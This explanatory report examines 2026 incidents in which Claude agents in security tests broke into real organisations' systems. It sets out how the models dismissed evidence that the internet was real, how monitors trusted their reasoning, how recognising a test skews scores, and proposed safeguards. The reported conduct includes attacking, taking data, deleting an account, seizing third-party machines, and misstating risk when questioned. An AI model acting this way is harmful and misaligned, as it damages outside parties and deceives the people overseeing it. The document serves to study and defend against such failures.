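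Acting late also requires a known deadline. Auto GCAS can calculate the last moment for a safe recovery, but a fire service can't calculate how long a trapped resident will survive, so it doesn't know how long the drone can keep looking before it sends an alert. And waiting helps only if new evidence arrives. Tracking the Tornado for a few more seconds would probably have corrected the Patriot computer's reading, but another minute of the same thermal picture may not correct the drone's.

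An override is easy to build, but it helps only if the pilot can tell that the system is wrong. An F-16 pilot can often see whether the ground is close, but a pilot overruling a learned system may have no such simple check, and automation bias makes the pilot more likely to accept the system's output. Halldale reports that the European pilots' association considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aviation uses where nobody can follow how they reach a decision. A certifier who relies on an override should measure how quickly ordinary pilots use it amid all the other alarms that the same fault would set off.

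## AI agents that attacked real systems during security tests

An F-16's ground-collision system can check its position against a terrain map, but an AI agent in a computer network has to infer where it is from the text it reads. In 2026 Anthropic found that four of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions falsely said they were in a simulation with no internet access.

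These were hacking exercises in which the models' task was to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary work would cause harm. They are relevant here because researchers measured how the models had interpreted their surroundings. The researchers could replay a run from any point with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human crew such as that of a Patriot battery.

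### How the exercises reached real systems

An *agent* is a language model that issues commands to software, reads the results and decides what to do next. Each Claude agent had a "capture-the-flag" task: to break into a fictional target machine and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises, and an error in the set-up left the machines with internet access. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. No prompt stated which systems the agents were allowed to attack.

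Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry to break into its target, a fictional company. Fifteen outside systems, probably all scanners run by security firms, installed the package. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

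An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut it down after 24 hours. While searching for the target, the model broke into an unrelated company's system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. In the same run, it tried to end the task seven more times and also took control of a third party's machine.

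A human reviewer would have had hours to step in, but nobody did. The runs lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5 settled on its plan at about the 67th of its 1,881 actions and published the package at about the 1,400th. At an even pace, those actions were at least seven hours apart. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally used software to review only a sample of evaluation records after the runs ended. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models.

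### How the models misread their surroundings

Mythos 5 dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet. Early in the run, it wrote that the registry's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet" and that publishing a malicious package there would be a real attack and not okay. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. When security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

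Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope, because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. When researchers paused the record and questioned the model, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorisation 75% of the time. It always said that nobody had granted the authorisation when asked who had. In replays, adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still accessed the company's systems about two-thirds of the time. A notice forbidding access cut that rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining access was harmless browsing or other reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

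Opus 4.7 would have passed an assessment that tested only whether agents can tell real systems from simulated ones, and not whether they check that they have permission.

The research model tested its surroundings and deliberated for about 50,000 tokens (words and parts of words). Some evidence was confusing. For example, security certificates were genuine, but a few replies arrived implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. About 600 actions later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

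Two of the models might have caused no harm if the exercise had given them the minimum-risk action they needed, a working way to quit. In replays where researchers gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had such a command, but the command didn't work.

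### What changed Mythos 5's behaviour

Anthropic's researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed each tool output (the text that a command returns) to separate copies of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Otherwise, it described the output as part of the simulation (72%) or did not address whether it was real (27%).

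This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the copies had not read the false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusts such a statement should need several signs before rejecting it. Suppose the statement justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a good simulation. After seven signs, the odds in favour of the real internet would be

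**3⁷ ÷ 1,000 ≈ 2.2 to 1**

Many of the signs in the run were related, so they should count for less than this, but there were far more than seven of them.

After the model committed to its plan, it also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked it about this possibility. The model acknowledged it in about 88% of its answers shortly after settling on the plan, about 15% by the 250th action, and near zero when it published the package.

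Next, the researchers edited the outputs to look more like those of a real network. At the point where the model was about to commit to the plan, it now said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Its behavior changed only when an added line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

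The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently the model had read it.

| Model turns between reminder and action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the scope, and to phrase it as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment, which might be false. That removes the false premise that misled these models. But a prompt comes at the start of a run that may last more than a thousand actions, and in the replays a reminder lost more than half its effect in three turns. A rule at the start might still work better than these figures suggest, because it could stop the model from adopting a harmful plan. The replays started from records that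 already contained many steps towards the attack, so the model may partly have been continuing the pattern.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

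In November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst of these runs in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model was continuing from a summary of earlier work, which they edited to show that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay. When the summary also had a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. That looks worse than Anthropic's result with the unambiguous line, but here the model could work for up to 50 turns, long enough for a warning to lose its effect. Six of the seven models the team tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would hurt real people.

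### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and the company took this as what they believed. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

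If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, evidence against that belief should have changed the model's actions as well as its statements. In the replays, stronger cues mainly changed its statements. The share of answers acknowledging possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see.

The model also often lowered its estimate of the risk when challenged. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then at 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. When it had given some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it answered 56% of the time that there was certainly no risk, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time. Even a 5% chance of attacking an outside organisation should have been enough to stop a practice exercise.

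None of this proves that the model was lying. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called its surroundings simulated, tools that translate its internal activity into words found signs that it was treating them as real. But these tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

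The July account also presented the research model, the newest of the three it covered, as somewhat reassuring because it stopped without prompting. When researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never have stopped. An assessor who read only the original record would have seen the model notice its mistake and correct it.

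A model's explanation can still be useful if someone tests it. Opus 4.7 said it was attacking a real company with permission, and its behaviour in the replays was consistent with that explanation. Evidence that the company was real had little effect, while evidence that the model lacked permission usually stopped it. Without the replays, an assessor could not have known that Opus 4.7's explanation was more reliable than Mythos 5's.

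### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor, a language model that reviews records after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated, and so classified the actions as permitted. When researchers removed that reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. It was even less independent than the second battery in the F/A-18 shootdown, because it took its account of the situation from the model it was checking.

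Removing the reasoning from the monitor's input would not always help. The same monitor caught the research model's attack, but probably only because the model had written about the harm it caused, since the monitor flagged none of that run's commands or results. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and responding to either alarm, would cover both cases but would also raise more false alarms.

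A filter that blocks dangerous actions by Anthropic's coding agents would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The filter has instructions to allow intended capture-the-flag work, which the research model's run closely resembled. The filters in released products flagged more than 40% of turns in every run, including many before the model reached the internet. They would have stopped the attacks, but also the legitimate exercise. To be useful in a security test, a monitor needs information about which systems are in scope. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors this information and to end any run that goes out of scope.

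### What the tests before release had left out

Anthropic audits its models before release, but it had never tested them on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added one and is adapting its tests to cover runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents working together.

The tests also did not clearly show the risk of a training decision. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks it had deliberately made impossible, rewarding the model for accepting failure. A second version, trained without those tasks, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable. The company now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and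 probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

Anthropic rebuilt the exercise as a full simulation to see whether newer models do better. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A separate test used ordinary coding tasks that were impossible to finish without crossing the boundary of the test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

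These figures are good evidence that the newer models behave better in such simulations, but little evidence of how they would behave on real systems. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that something in its surroundings was fake, and it was right. On the real internet it would be wrong, and the simulation can't show how often the model would say this there. The software that ran the tests also tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. And because Anthropic now uses these scenarios in every pre-release check, good scores may come to mean less if models are tuned to them.

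An independent investigation could help, especially if the investigators can see the original records. By September Anthropic had agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed a different document in October and relied on that report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR published it without redactions.

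### Models that suspect a test

A model may act more cautiously when it suspects researchers are checking its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models in their replays. Suspicion can also lead a model to take risks if it decides its surroundings are fake and expects no real harm, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

As an invented example of the first effect, suppose a model attacks in 10% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects that researchers are checking its conduct. If it suspects this in 60% of test runs but never in real use, the tests will show

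**0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 0% = 4%**

The real rate would be two and a half times as high, and repeating the same test would make the wrong figure more precise without correcting it.

Developers have started to measure how often such suspicion matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports figures from Anthropic's audits. In 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model had recognised a test were linked to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates whether this recognition made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An assessor would need to know both the direction and the size of the effect to correct a test score.

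Better simulations would reduce the problem, but the most capable models may be the hardest to fool. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model made more unsanctioned attacks than two earlier ones. Järviniemi and colleagues then had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. Earlier, in April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues directly tested whether models can distinguish an evaluation from real use (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). An assessor could require such a test alongside every safety score.

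Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because some models say the same thing in real use. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

### Agents that defend networks

None of these experiments tested an agent that responds to a cyberattack. Such an agent might watch a hospital's network, disconnect infected machines and cancel stolen passwords. It would have to answer questions like those the Claude models got wrong: whether the attack is real or a drill, whether a machine belongs to the hospital, and whether the agent has permission to act on that machine.

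A defending agent has a harder job than the models in the exercises. Stopping was the safe choice for those models, but a defending agent that stops leaves the intruder free to continue. The intruder can also tamper with what the agent reads. A false sentence saying that the intrusion is only a drill might stop the agent from defending a real system, if one clear sentence can stop an agent from attacking one.

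Time also limits human review. Suppose an attack spreads to a new hospital machine every 20 seconds and a reviewer needs three minutes to approve each disconnection. Nine more machines would be infected by the time the reviewer answers. But if the agent acts alone and wrongly disconnects the server behind the patient monitors, it causes an emergency. The hospital could let the agent disconnect office laptops without approval and require a person's approval for clinical systems, with staff on call who can respond in under three minutes.

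Before relying on the agent, the hospital could run it silently, as Copenhagen did with its call software, and compare its proposed actions with what the security team later found. Serious attacks are rare, so the team would also have to stage some. The agent must not be able to recognise the staged attacks, or the results will have the same weakness as those from the simulated hacking exercises.

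### A certified operational domain for agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose applying the idea of an operational domain to language-model agents. They would surround the model with three separately certified layers:

- The user layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intentions, policies and ethical rules before the agent observes anything.
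- The operational layer estimates the state of the world and decides whether it is inside the certified domain.
- The functional layer checks the agent's actions as it carries them out.

In one example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. The operational layer blocks one visit because that room is closed for a clinical procedure. A poorly lit corridor is still inside the domain if the robot moves slowly. When conditions fall outside the domain, the layer restricts the plan, calls a person or triggers a minimum-risk action. Inside the domain, it also sets which tools the agent may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint.

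The proposed domain covers physical conditions, sensors and context, as car makers' domains do, and also who may authorise which actions. A rule about authorisation addresses Opus 4.7's mistake, because a company can be real and reachable without being a permitted target.

If *U*, *O* and *F* are the probabilities that each layer keeps its guarantee, the probability that the whole system is safe is at least

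**U + O + F − 2**

The result is at least 97% if each layer's probability is 99%, but the minimum falls to 70% if each is 90%. The formula works even if the layers' failures are related, but somebody has to estimate the three probabilities, and do so again for each new version of the language model. Standard statistics for independent trials, such as the rule of three, don't directly apply because each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones.

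Bensalem and colleagues propose a design but have not shown that it works in a deployed agent. Checking three layers takes time, so they limit the design to agents that can wait before acting. It covers only single agents, and a layer that blocked every action would count as perfectly safe. If the same language model runs several layers, one error could make them all fail.

The operational layer also depends on an accurate estimate of the world. If Mythos 5 had supplied that estimate, the layer would have treated everything as simulated. For a security exercise, a simple program could check each connection against a list of permitted machines without determining whether the internet is real. The research model reached the internet by routing its traffic through the target machines, so the program would have to control the edge of the whole test network as well as the agent's own connection.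 A hospital's defending agent would need a similar list, but staff add and replace machines all the time, and the agent could not protect a machine missing from the list.
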